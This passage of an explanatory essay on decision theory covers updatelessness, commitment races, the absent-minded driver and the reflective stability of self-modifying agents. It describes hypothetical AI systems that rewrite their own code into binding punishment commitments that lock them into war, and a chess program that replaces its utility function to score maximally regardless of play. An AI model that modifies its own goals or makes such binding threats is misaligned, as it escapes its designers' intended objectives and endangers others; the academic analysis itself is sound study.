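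A prior can also contain strange worlds that distort decisions in other worlds. In Demski's *Lizard World*, the inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to decide case by case in other worlds. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega, even though she can see that she is on Earth, because she doesn't use that observation to rank policies. Even if her prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward worth more than about $45 million outweighs the $45 she would expect from a policy of paying Omega. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar environments, and a broad prior will include many worlds as odd as this one.

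Demski considers a compromise he calls *eventual learning*. At time t, the agent ranks policies by the beliefs she had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) = t/10, she decides in week 100 by her beliefs from week 10. She will stop paying for the single coin toss once those older beliefs include its result, but she can still pay if Omega tosses a new coin every week. Demski uses this rule to show what an agent with a fixed prior may fail to do, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

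A defender of fixed priors can object that an updateless agent gives up money only when her prior gives her a reason to, and that she has no other beliefs to go by. Demski replies that such a reason is good only if the prior describes the world well. An agent can expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they will be. He imagines designers who want to give an AI system the human prior but can only narrow it down to two candidates. If giving half weight to the wrong candidate would lead to catastrophe, they should want the system to find out which is right and discard the other.

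### Races to commit

An agent who understands these dangers might decide to think for longer before binding herself, but other agents can make that delay leave her worse off. In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose the payoffs to one driver are as follows.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
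| She swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| She keeps going | 0 | −10 |

Two drivers are heading toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other does best to swerve, and she wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents who choose only by expected consequences can be drawn into similar contests, in which each tries to commit before the other does.

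The danger of the race depends on what the drivers believe at the start. Let r be the probability that the other driver commits at the same moment, and suppose that both will swerve if neither commits. Committing has an expected payoff of −10r, and holding back has an expected payoff of −r − 0.5(1 − r) = −0.5 − 0.5r. Committing is therefore better if r is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver initially guesses that r is 1%, both commit and both get −10, although a more accurate guess would have led either of them to hold back.

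According to Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much she has learned about the other's commitments when she makes her own, not necessarily on clock time. If, before committing, she works out that the other driver will keep going, her best reply is to swerve, so she has a reason to commit before she thinks about him too carefully. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, so the pressure to commit first is also pressure to adopt a whole policy early.

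In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of how much it is fair to demand. When they meet years later, each counts the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo argues that even systems that become this capable may not foresee the danger in time, because they have an incentive to commit early, when they may be less capable. People seldom carry out devastating threats, but he replies that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, just by altering its code. He is not certain that the problem is large, but he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

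Kokotajlo's warning concerns agents who always make the best reply to a commitment they discover. An agent can remove the reward for committing first by sometimes refusing. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide and get nothing if either refuses. One has committed to taking $6, and the other considers an even split fair. If the second accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the first can expect just under $5, which is less than a fair offer would bring. But if the first sincerely regards $6 as its fair share and will not back down, the two lose the whole $10 about one time in six.

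### Keeping the policy open to revision

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a way for a policy-level agent to recover from a commitment she made in ignorance. They distinguish being uncertain of a possibility from being unaware of it. A board game player can assign a probability to a rule she is unsure about, but not to one she has never thought of. When a *closed-minded* updateless agent becomes aware of something new, she keeps to her plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of it, then follows the best policy still available according to that prior.

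In their version of chicken, Alice faces a predictor who moves first but foresees her whole policy. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she would keep going even if he did, and otherwise keeps going. A "crazy" predictor always keeps going. Let c be the prior probability that he is crazy. If Alice's payoffs are like those in the table, always keeping going is worth −10c, because she crashes only if the predictor is crazy. Swerving whenever he keeps going is worth −1, because both types keep going against that policy. She should therefore choose the swerving policy if c is above 1/10.

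Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to keeping going and expects him to swerve, but he doesn't, and only then does it occur to her that he might be crazy. If she decides that c should have been 1/2, her old plan was worth −5, which is worse than the −1 from swerving, so she abandons it and swerves. If she decides that c should have been 5%, the old plan was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps going and crashes. An agent who updated in the ordinary way would swerve in both cases, since keeping going can now only hurt her. Open-minded agents are still updateless, because they revise the prior when they discover a possibility but don't condition it on what they have seen.

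A normal predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve when he keeps going, he keeps going, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever that would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into a real crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both safe from this kind of exploitation and best by the revised prior. They think the agent should follow the revised prior and accept sometimes being exploited.

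The proposal fits well with Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which ranks strategies by the initial beliefs an agent ought to have had, rather than those she actually had. If what she ought to have believed depends on the possibilities she now knows of, it changes as she discovers more, and her best strategy may change too. She can then correct a bad start while still choosing at the level of policies.

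Both views need an account of what those beliefs should be. One popular rule keeps the ratios between old probabilities the same. Under this rule, an agent who thought rain twice as likely as snow before she had heard of hail should still think so afterwards. Macé and colleagues note the objection that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original proposers adds that a prior may also change because the agent has thought further about how to set priors.

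In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, its defenders argue that reserving some prior probability for surprises doesn't avoid the problem, because it doesn't tell Alice what to do once she has thought of crazy predictors in particular. She still has to choose whether to judge her commitment by her old, less informed prior or by a better one.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would later want to close her mind only if staying open takes more computation, she fears it will lead her to beliefs or preferences she now rejects, or others respond differently to a closed mind. The last condition applies when a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. This again gives her a reason to bind herself early, but only if someone will examine the policy.

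### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), the agent keeps her original probabilities but no longer lets a policy sacrifice one hypothesis entirely to another. Suppose an AI system's designers think humans are equally likely to value only puppies or only rainbows, and the system will quickly find out which. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis concerns only the universe in which it is true, making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. An updateless system therefore learns what humans value and acts on it.

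The result changes if, under each hypothesis, what the system would do in the other universe also counts at full value. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while matching the universe is still worth 95, so the updateless system makes rainbows even after it has conclusive evidence that humans value puppies.

As a remedy, Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the system does what an ordinary updating agent would do, which in this example is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Any agreement must leave each of them at least as well off as it would be without one, and the system picks the policy with the highest product of their gains. Always making rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis, so the negotiation excludes it. Here neither side can gain without the other losing, so the system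 keeps making what humans value.

One reader objected that if both hypotheses are indifferent between universes, the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what people actually want. If they describe uncertainty about what people want, he thinks a policy that protects the true values, whichever they are, is better than gambling on a guess. He also admits the method fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains can never rise above zero, even if other hypotheses could benefit.

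### Deciding which information to use

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updateless agents still face a trade-off between committing early and committing late. An agent has to decide, for each piece of information, whether to let her acts depend on it. If she does, she can make the best reply to what she learns, but others may exploit this. In Chicken, for example, a driver without a steering wheel exploits one who looks before choosing. An agent who ignores the information is harder to exploit but may crash. She can't avoid the decision by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice would itself depend on what she had learned. Soto thinks no rule settles which information to use independently of the agent's beliefs, so two updateless agents with different priors may decide differently and come into conflict.

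Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as her past self would have wanted, so she never needs to stay ignorant. Soto accepts this description but says the argument still holds. The agent in the coin game watches the practice tosses in both versions but uses them in only one, which she can do because she knows how Omega will treat them. An agent who must decide how her acts will depend on other people's commitments before she knows much about those people can rely only on her prior to judge which version she is in.

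Another reader suggested that an agent should update on the results of her own calculations but not on what she observes. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still cooperate in ordinary Newcomblike problems. She would refuse Omega if it used a digit of π that she had calculated, but the reader doubted that such cases are common and was willing to accept the loss. Soto objected that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents may not respect it, since they can gain by committing before they have done their calculations. Soto still thinks most deliberation is probably safe in practice.

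Soto also does not expect greater intelligence alone to solve the problem. A system that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents would find better ways both to cooperate and to gain an advantage over each other.

The reader also pointed out that an agent who updates on her calculations could still make a special commitment when she expects a problem that calls for one. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose the commitment before she had thought much about anything, so it might be a bad one. This objection is serious for a commitment meant to cover every future problem, but much weaker for a commitment about a single game whose rules and payoffs she already knows.

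## Which behaviours still separate the modified agent from an updateless one?

Suppose a causal agent accepts the risks of committing early and rewrites itself at 7am. The table compares the resulting agent, son-of-CDT, with a causal agent that never had the chance to modify itself and with an agent that was updateless from the start. Omega predicts perfectly, and both causal agents are certain that they are not simulations run by a predictor.

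| Case | Unmodified causal agent | Son-of-CDT, modified at 7am | Updateless from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, Omega scans the agent at 8am | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, Omega scanned the agent at 6am | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, Omega works at noon from a copy of the code saved at 6:59am | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
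| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy made at 8am | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin that a distant factory builds at 8am from the original design | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin unseen at 7am, Omega examines the agent at 8am | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin unseen at 7am, Omega examined the agent at 6am | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
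| Counterfactual mugging, agent saw heads at 6:30am | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Son-of-CDT gives the updateless answer in three of the eight cases and the ordinary causal answer in the other five. In two of those five, the other party acts or predicts after 7am, so clock time does not explain the difference.

### Snapshots and distant twins

In the third case, Omega reads the saved code at noon, sees that the program was about to rewrite itself, works out what the new program will do, and fills the box accordingly. Omega does this hours after the modification, but the modification doesn't affect what Omega puts in the box. If a power cut had stopped the agent at 7am, Omega would have read the same file at noon and reached the same conclusion. A causal agent choosing its new rule at 7am therefore treats the contents of the box as fixed, just as it would if Omega had filled the box the day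 before.

A second predictor might start work at the same minute and know just as much about the agent, but learn it by reading the new code. Son-of-CDT takes one box from this predictor and gets $1,000,000, but takes both boxes from the first and gets $1,000. The two cases differ only in how the predictor got its information.

The agent cannot affect the distant twin either, for the same reason. Like a clone made before 7am, the twin rewrites itself just as the agent did, and the two then defect against each other. If the twin is built on Mars, a radio signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to arrive, so nothing the agent does at 7:00 can affect what the twin does at 7:02. The agent also cannot affect a twin built next door, even a year later, if the factory never observes the agent.

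The agent's self-modification can sometimes affect what the twin does. If the twin will read the agent's new code before moving, and will cooperate only with a program that is going to cooperate, then Son-of-CDT cooperates.

An updateless agent also defects against some players. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal and 0 for being betrayed), suppose the two players act alike with probability m. The expected payoff is 2m for cooperating and 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m for defecting, so cooperating is better only if m is above 75%. Against a stranger who reasons quite differently, the updateless agent and the modified agent both defect.

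The difference between son-of-CDT and an updateless agent can reasonably be treated as a technicality, as some writers do, if everyone the agent deals with will study it after the change. The difference is harder to dismiss when two systems must each demand a share of something before either has seen the other's code. Son-of-CDT then has no causal reason to demand less because the two systems' demands are linked. An updateless agent does have a reason to demand less, but only if both systems reach their demands by closely similar reasoning, and systems built by different people may not.

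### Coins seen and unseen

With coins, what the agent knows when it modifies itself also matters. Suppose the coin landed at 6am but nobody has told the agent the result. The agent cannot influence the coin, but it still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. As before, Omega asks for $10 on heads and gives $100 on tails to agents that would have paid on heads.

If Omega will examine the agent at 8am, a rule of paying on heads is worth the usual $45, so the causal agent adopts it. If Omega examined the agent at 6am, the causal agent treats the reward on tails as settled. The rule is then worth −$5, because it costs $10 half the time and gains nothing. If the agent has already seen heads, the rule is worth −$10. If it has seen tails but Omega has yet to examine it, the agent gains $100 by adopting the rule and knows it will never have to pay.

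The updateless agent adopts the rule in all of these cases. If the agent has seen heads, this is a loss in the actual world, and the loss grows if Omega keeps returning because of the same toss, as in Demski's weekly version. Son-of-CDT refuses each time if it saw the coin before 7am. If it first saw the coin after 7am, and Omega examined the agent after the modification, it pays each time, as the updateless agent does.

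### When the agent never learns the date of the scan

An agent may know that somebody has scanned it but not when. Suppose a perfect predictor scanned the agent after the modification with probability q and before the modification with probability 1 − q. The agent will never find out which, so it needs one rule for both cases.

If the scan came afterwards, a rule of taking one box brings $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both brings $1,000, a difference of $999,000. If the scan came earlier, the contents of the box are fixed, and taking one box loses $1,000. By causal reasoning, committing to one box therefore gains

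q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

This is positive if q is above 0.1%. Son-of-CDT will then take one box even if the scan came first. A predictor that is right 75% of the time raises the threshold to just 0.2%. Someone who watched son-of-CDT play only games like this would have trouble telling it from an updateless agent.

One way to tell the two agents apart is to offer to sell them the date of the scan. If Son-of-CDT knew the date, it would take one box after a late scan and both after an early one, gaining an extra $1,000 whenever the scan was early. If q is one half, it would pay up to $500 for the date in advance. An updateless agent would pay nothing, because it takes one box either way.

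The threshold is low here because the agent could gain a thousand times what it gives up. In general, the threshold equals the agent's expected loss from following the rule divided by its gain if the other party responds to its new code.

| Problem | Cost of the rule | Gain if the other party responds to the new code | Causal agent commits if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
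| Counterfactual mugging, coin unseen | $5 | $50 | 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 50% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, q is the probability that the opponent is a copy of the modified agent rather than a twin from the old design. Cooperating always takes 1 from the agent's payoff, but adds 2 if the opponent cooperates as a result. The modified agent is therefore indifferent when it estimates q at 1/2, and a small change in that estimate can reverse its behaviour. The updateless agent cooperates with both kinds of opponent.

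### Predictors that cannot foresee the change

Son-of-CDT gets $1,000 from a predictor that scanned the agent at 6am and foresaw the modification, while an agent that was already updateless at 6am gets $1,000,000.

A weaker predictor might know exactly what each decision theory recommends but not which theory an undecided agent will adopt. Suppose it guesses, with probability g, that the agent will be updateless. It fills the box only if it makes that guess and its model of the updateless theory predicts taking one box.

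An agent that already follows the updateless theory asks what would happen if the theory gave a different answer. If the theory recommended both boxes, the predictor's model would too, and the box would certainly be empty. Taking one box is therefore worth g × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box if g is above 0.1%.

An agent that is still choosing its theory at 7am is in a different position. Its choice has no causal or logical effect on the predictor's guess. With g at one half, becoming updateless is worth $500,000, while adopting a theory that differs only in taking both boxes from this one predictor is worth $501,000. So even an undecided agent that accepts logical dependence has a reason to write this exception into its new code. The exception gains the extra $1,000 because the predictor models the standard theory and not the altered one.

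The same point applies to people, who are more complicated than any decision theory they might adopt. A predictor could easily predict what a convinced one-boxer will do when faced with two boxes, but find it much harder to predict whether a wavering person will become a one-boxer.

### What a commitment costs

A causal agent has to commit in time and may have to pay to do so, while an updateless agent needs no commitment. Suppose rewriting the code costs $9,000 in the example with the unknown scan. The causal agent then commits only if q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 is more than $9,000, which raises the threshold for q from 0.1% to 1%. Between those two values, the cost stops it from making a change it would otherwise make. An updateless agent behaves the same way at any value of q and doesn't have to spend the $9,000.

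An agent uses resources once to make a general rewrite that covers many later problems, but it must use them again for each contract with a third party. A rewrite that isn't worthwhile for a single game can therefore be worthwhile for an agent that expects many scans. But a causal agent that gives Newcomblike problems almost no probability will not use any resources to prepare for them, and will take both boxes if one turns up.

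### What an evidential agent keeps

An evidential agent that rewrites itself still takes account of some correlations that a causal agent ignores. If the prediction in Newcomb's problem is based on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent would still commit to taking both boxes. According to Cooper and colleagues, an evidential agent would commit to taking one box, because making that commitment is good evidence that one-boxing was predicted. It would also take one box without any commitment.

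Commitment matters to the evidential agent when it will see something before it acts. Suppose Omega scanned the agent at 6am and filled the boxes for transparent Newcomb at 6:30, behind a curtain that opens at 9am. At 7am the agent has not seen the million. Committing to leave the $1,000 behind is evidence that the million is there, so the agent commits. Son-of-CDT doesn't, because committing can't change what is already in the boxes. If the evidential agent had peeked at 6:45 and seen the million, committing would give it no new evidence about the box, and it would plan to take both.

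The evidential agent therefore still departs from the updateless answer when it has already observed the relevant fact, and the causal agent also does so when it can no longer affect that fact. In the table of eight cases, an evidential agent that rewrote itself at 7am would give the updateless answer in the first seven. It would take one box from a predictor that used an old scan or an old snapshot, and it would cooperate with the distant twin. It would also commit to paying Omega if it had not seen the coin, even if Omega had already examined it. It would refuse only after seeing heads. These answers assume that the commitment is evidence about the other party. That evidence could be much weaker if Omega looked only at how the agent would have behaved without any chance to modify itself.

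Keeping every unobserved correlation can also be a disadvantage. In Newcomb's Soda, an evidential agent that commits before drinking chooses vanilla, which has the higher expected value at that point. Suppose instead that it can commit only after drinking, and that the soda's unconscious effect influences its commitments as much as its other choices. Committing to chocolate is then evidence that it drank the soda that pays $1,000,000, so it commits to chocolate. An agent that evaluated the choice from its position before drinking would still choose vanilla, because choosing chocolate cannot affect which soda it received.

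### The absent-minded driver

Even without a commitment, a causal agent can have reason to take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation. Economists studied the underlying problem in a setting without predictors.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, and he has no device to remind him.

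He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans never to exit, he gets 1. But he can let chance decide each time. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he reaches an exit, he has to consider which one it is. With this plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein propose that his beliefs be proportional to these frequencies, which gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first exit and 0.4 that he is at the second.

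Suppose he now reconsiders his rule for this exit and any later one. If he keeps to his plan, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. If he switches to continuing with probability 1/3, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences have not changed since the bar and he knew then that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, since a person who has chosen the best plan should not need to reconsider it when nothing has changed.

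The switch is a mistake if he makes it every time, because he will then make it at the first exit, and his plan will be worth 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1, less than the 4/3 he started with. If he allows for his own reconsidering and looks for a rule he would not change, he arrives at exiting with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. His reasoning resembles son-of-CDT's, which chooses a rule for everything from now on while holding the past fixed.

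A strictly case-by-case driver does better. He considers only what to do at *this* exit and assumes he will follow the original plan at the other.

| | If this is the first exit (0.6) | If this is the second exit (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Piccione and Rubinstein treat the absent-minded driver as a collection of separate selves, each of whom decides independently at one exit. Exiting and continuing are then equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the best plan.

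### From the driver to the predictor

An agent whose predictor simulates it is like the driver, because it makes one decision in two places and can't tell which place it is in. The driver assigns each place a probability proportional to the number of times the driver can expect to be there, a rule known as *thirding*, or the *self-indication assumption*.

Cooper and colleagues restate Piccione and Rubinstein's result for agents of this kind. If outcomes depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent, then a causal agent using thirding can follow any policy that is best ex ante without wanting to deviate. They also cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 result that a causal agent without memory can follow any updateless policy if it uses the self-indication assumption.

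A theorem by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which Cooper and colleagues also restate, identifies all the policies that such an agent can settle on. It comes from their study of *de se* choice, in which an agent first forms beliefs about where it is and then evaluates an act at that one place. Write π for the policy and E[u | π] for its expected utility ex ante. The agent can settle on π if and only if, for every act a,

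∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0.

In words, shifting the policy slightly towards any act does not raise its ex ante value at first. The driver's case shows why thirding leads to this condition. Suppose he becomes slightly more likely to continue at both exits. At the first exit, which he reaches on every trip, continuing is worth 2 more than exiting. At the second, which he reaches on 2/3 of trips, it is worth 3 less. The total effect is 1 × 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0. If he instead weights the two differences by his beliefs, he uses 0.6 and 0.4, which are 1 and 2/3 scaled to add up to 1, so the total is still 0.

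This reasoning can make even an unmodified causal agent pay in counterfactual mugging after it has seen heads. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega simulates the agent seeing heads and observes whether it pays. An agent that sees heads then considers itself equally likely to be real or the simulation. Paying costs $10 if it is real and earns the real agent $100 if it is the simulation, for an average gain of $45, the same figure that led the causal agent to commit before the toss. This reasoning can reverse the causal agent's answers in the table whenever Omega predicts by simulation, even if the scan was old.

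However, the simulated agent has to care about the agent outside the simulation. If it wanted only money that it could spend itself, it would have no reason to help.

### Why the result holds in only one direction

A policy can pass Oesterheld and Conitzer's test without being the best one, although every best policy passes. Suppose the first exit were worth 1 to the driver, the second 0 and the motel 4. His best plan would be never to exit, which is worth 4. But if he expects always to exit, he concludes that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. Each decision is right given the other, so he stays with the worse plan. In the bar, he would pay up to 3 for a device that stopped him from exiting.

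Cooper and colleagues give a case in which even the worst policy passes. Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each cooperate or defect. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Each time she decides, Theodora behaves as though she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

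She can settle on three policies.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The third policy is the best and the second is the worst. At the worst policy, a slight shift in either direction barely changes her expected value, so she has no incentive to move. Whether she ends up at the best one depends on which policy she expects to follow. An updateless agent compares the three values and picks the highest.

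That comparison can be difficult to make. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), deciding whether any strategy reaches a target value, or whether all of them fall short by some margin, is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The policies a causal agent can settle on are, according to the paper, much better suited to optimisation algorithms. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the counterpart for evidential agents, the policies such an agent can settle on if it uses a different rule, *generalized double halving*, to form beliefs about where it is.

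The agent must also be unable to rule out that it is the copy. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down and sees black shoes knows that she is not the one in brown, so she has no reason to think that her choice might be the other's. Their choices are as closely linked as before, but as an ordinary causal agent she goes back to defecting. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues let an agent include beings that see something different from what it sees among those it might be. An agent that excludes such beings will cooperate only if it could commit beforehand and the commitment would influence its twin.

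## Is policy-level choice the only kind that leaves itself unchanged?

A causal agent that expects predictors to examine it would replace its own decision procedure, while a fully updateless agent seems to have no reason to. Demski and colleagues treat whether an agent would keep its own procedure as a test of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. How much we can conclude from this test depends on what counts as leaving oneself unchanged and on which other procedures also pass.

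### Two senses of reflective stability

An agent is reflectively stable in a weak sense if it is willing to keep its current procedure, and in a strong sense only if it would refuse every replacement of a different kind. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls the weak property "reflective consistency" and uses "stability" only for the strong one. Its example is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option with high enough expected utility instead of looking for the best one.

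Suppose a satisficer accepts anything worth at least 50. It expects 55 from building another satisficer and 80 from building a maximiser, which always takes the best option. It might build either, since both are good enough, so it is stable only in the weak sense. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable in the strong sense, at least in its goal, because it would build only agents that also want paperclips. A causal agent that expects a scan tomorrow is not stable even in the weak sense.

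An agent's goals can be stable even if its way of reasoning is not. The paperclip agent may willingly change how it reasons if that leads to more paperclips. Arbital also warns against reading "stable" as "good", since few people would want a paperclip maximiser to stay as it is.

### When nobody predicts the agent

The simplest setting has no predictors. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues ask when letting an agent rewrite itself is harmless. In one version, the agent can replace its policy at any step, and in another it can replace its utility function. They judge the agent's performance by its original utility function.

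One of their examples is a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program values each later step at 90% of the one before, so a score of 1 at every step totals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it keeps its original function, its expected average score is 0.6, for a total of 6. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its average score by the original function will fall to 0.1, for a total of 1.

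Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which the program might evaluate the change.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it installs | 6 | 1 |

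The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise the change will affect its play, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a possible successor would act badly after some observation, it has a lower expected value than one that would act well, because the model gives every observation at least a small probability. An agent that is choosing optimally therefore doesn't install it. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so the agent might install a successor that would play badly in chess positions that will never arise.

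Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The ignorant agent also meets that condition, although it is just as willing to wreck itself, so the weak sense of stability guarantees very little. The newer theorem is closer to the strong sense because it proves that *every* optimal policy avoids harmful changes, though a realistic agent may still rewrite itself to run faster.

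Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent decides case by case, although they do not discuss causal decision theory. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value given everything it has observed. It has no motive to become a different kind of agent because the model assumes *modification independence*, which means that what the agent observes may depend on its outward acts but not on the policy it has installed. The fruit grower was in the same position, since the frost did not depend on the grower's policy. A case-by-case agent can therefore be stable if nobody responds to its policy.

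### When the agent makes small mistakes

The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but replaces the perfect optimiser with an *ε-optimizer*, which chooses actions whose expected value is within a small amount ε of the best available.

A mistake of size ε can hide a much larger loss later on. Write γ for the weight that the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. If its policy at step t will waste an amount δ, that waste counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. The agent tolerates it as long as this is no more than ε, so the expected loss at step t can be as large as

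min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The second term is the most that the agent could ever lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 at step 23 and about 1.03 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can actually lose this much, up to a factor of γ. The possible loss grows more slowly for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, it takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

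Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, however long it runs. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to one percentage point, it loses at most about 1.65. The errors do not build up, because such an agent would never install a successor it judged to be worse, and its judgement is nearly correct.

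Like the satisficer, the ε-optimizer will accept a successor that is nearly good enough, and that successor may be much worse from a later point of view. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline so far. Someone who truly cares less about later steps has little to worry about, since the loss as seen from the first step never exceeds 0.01. The decline becomes serious if the designers care about the distant future and included discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

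Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. If an agent enlarges the set of hypotheses it considers, its data may no longer be enough to pick out a good one. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues on this conflict between changes that raise utility and changes that preserve learning. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) also examines an agent that keeps the same set of hypotheses but changes its learning algorithm. Under certain conditions, capping the total size of its learning steps keeps its performance on new data close to its performance on the training data.

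### A theorem for agents that choose whole policies

Demski and colleagues drop the assumption that nobody responds to the agent's policy. They say that a property of an agent *tiles*, or repeats over time like tiles across a floor, if the agent has no motive to change it. They treat the agent as a series of decision points. An earlier point *trusts* a later one if, given the chance to modify the later one, it would not prefer to do so.

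Their first theorem relies on the idea of an *effective policy*, which is what a policy amounts to once all its self-modifications have taken effect. Suppose an agent would refuse to pay Omega on heads, but its policy is to edit its code at 7am so that it will pay. Its effective policy is then to pay on heads.

1. Replace the edit with a lookalike act that seems the same from outside but changes nothing. Demski and colleagues give the example of a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.
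2. Write the acts that the edit would have forced directly into the policy. Here, "refuse on heads" becomes "pay on heads".
3. Leave everything else as it was, and repeat until no edits remain.

The result is a policy of pretending to edit at 7am and then paying on heads. Demski and colleagues write eff(π) for the effective policy of π and assume that the steps always lead to a single answer. This assumption rules out endless loops of edits, edits that compete to change the same act, and edits that might fail.

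They also assume *policy fairness*, which says that the value of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | the agent's policy is π₁] = E[u | the agent's policy is π₂].

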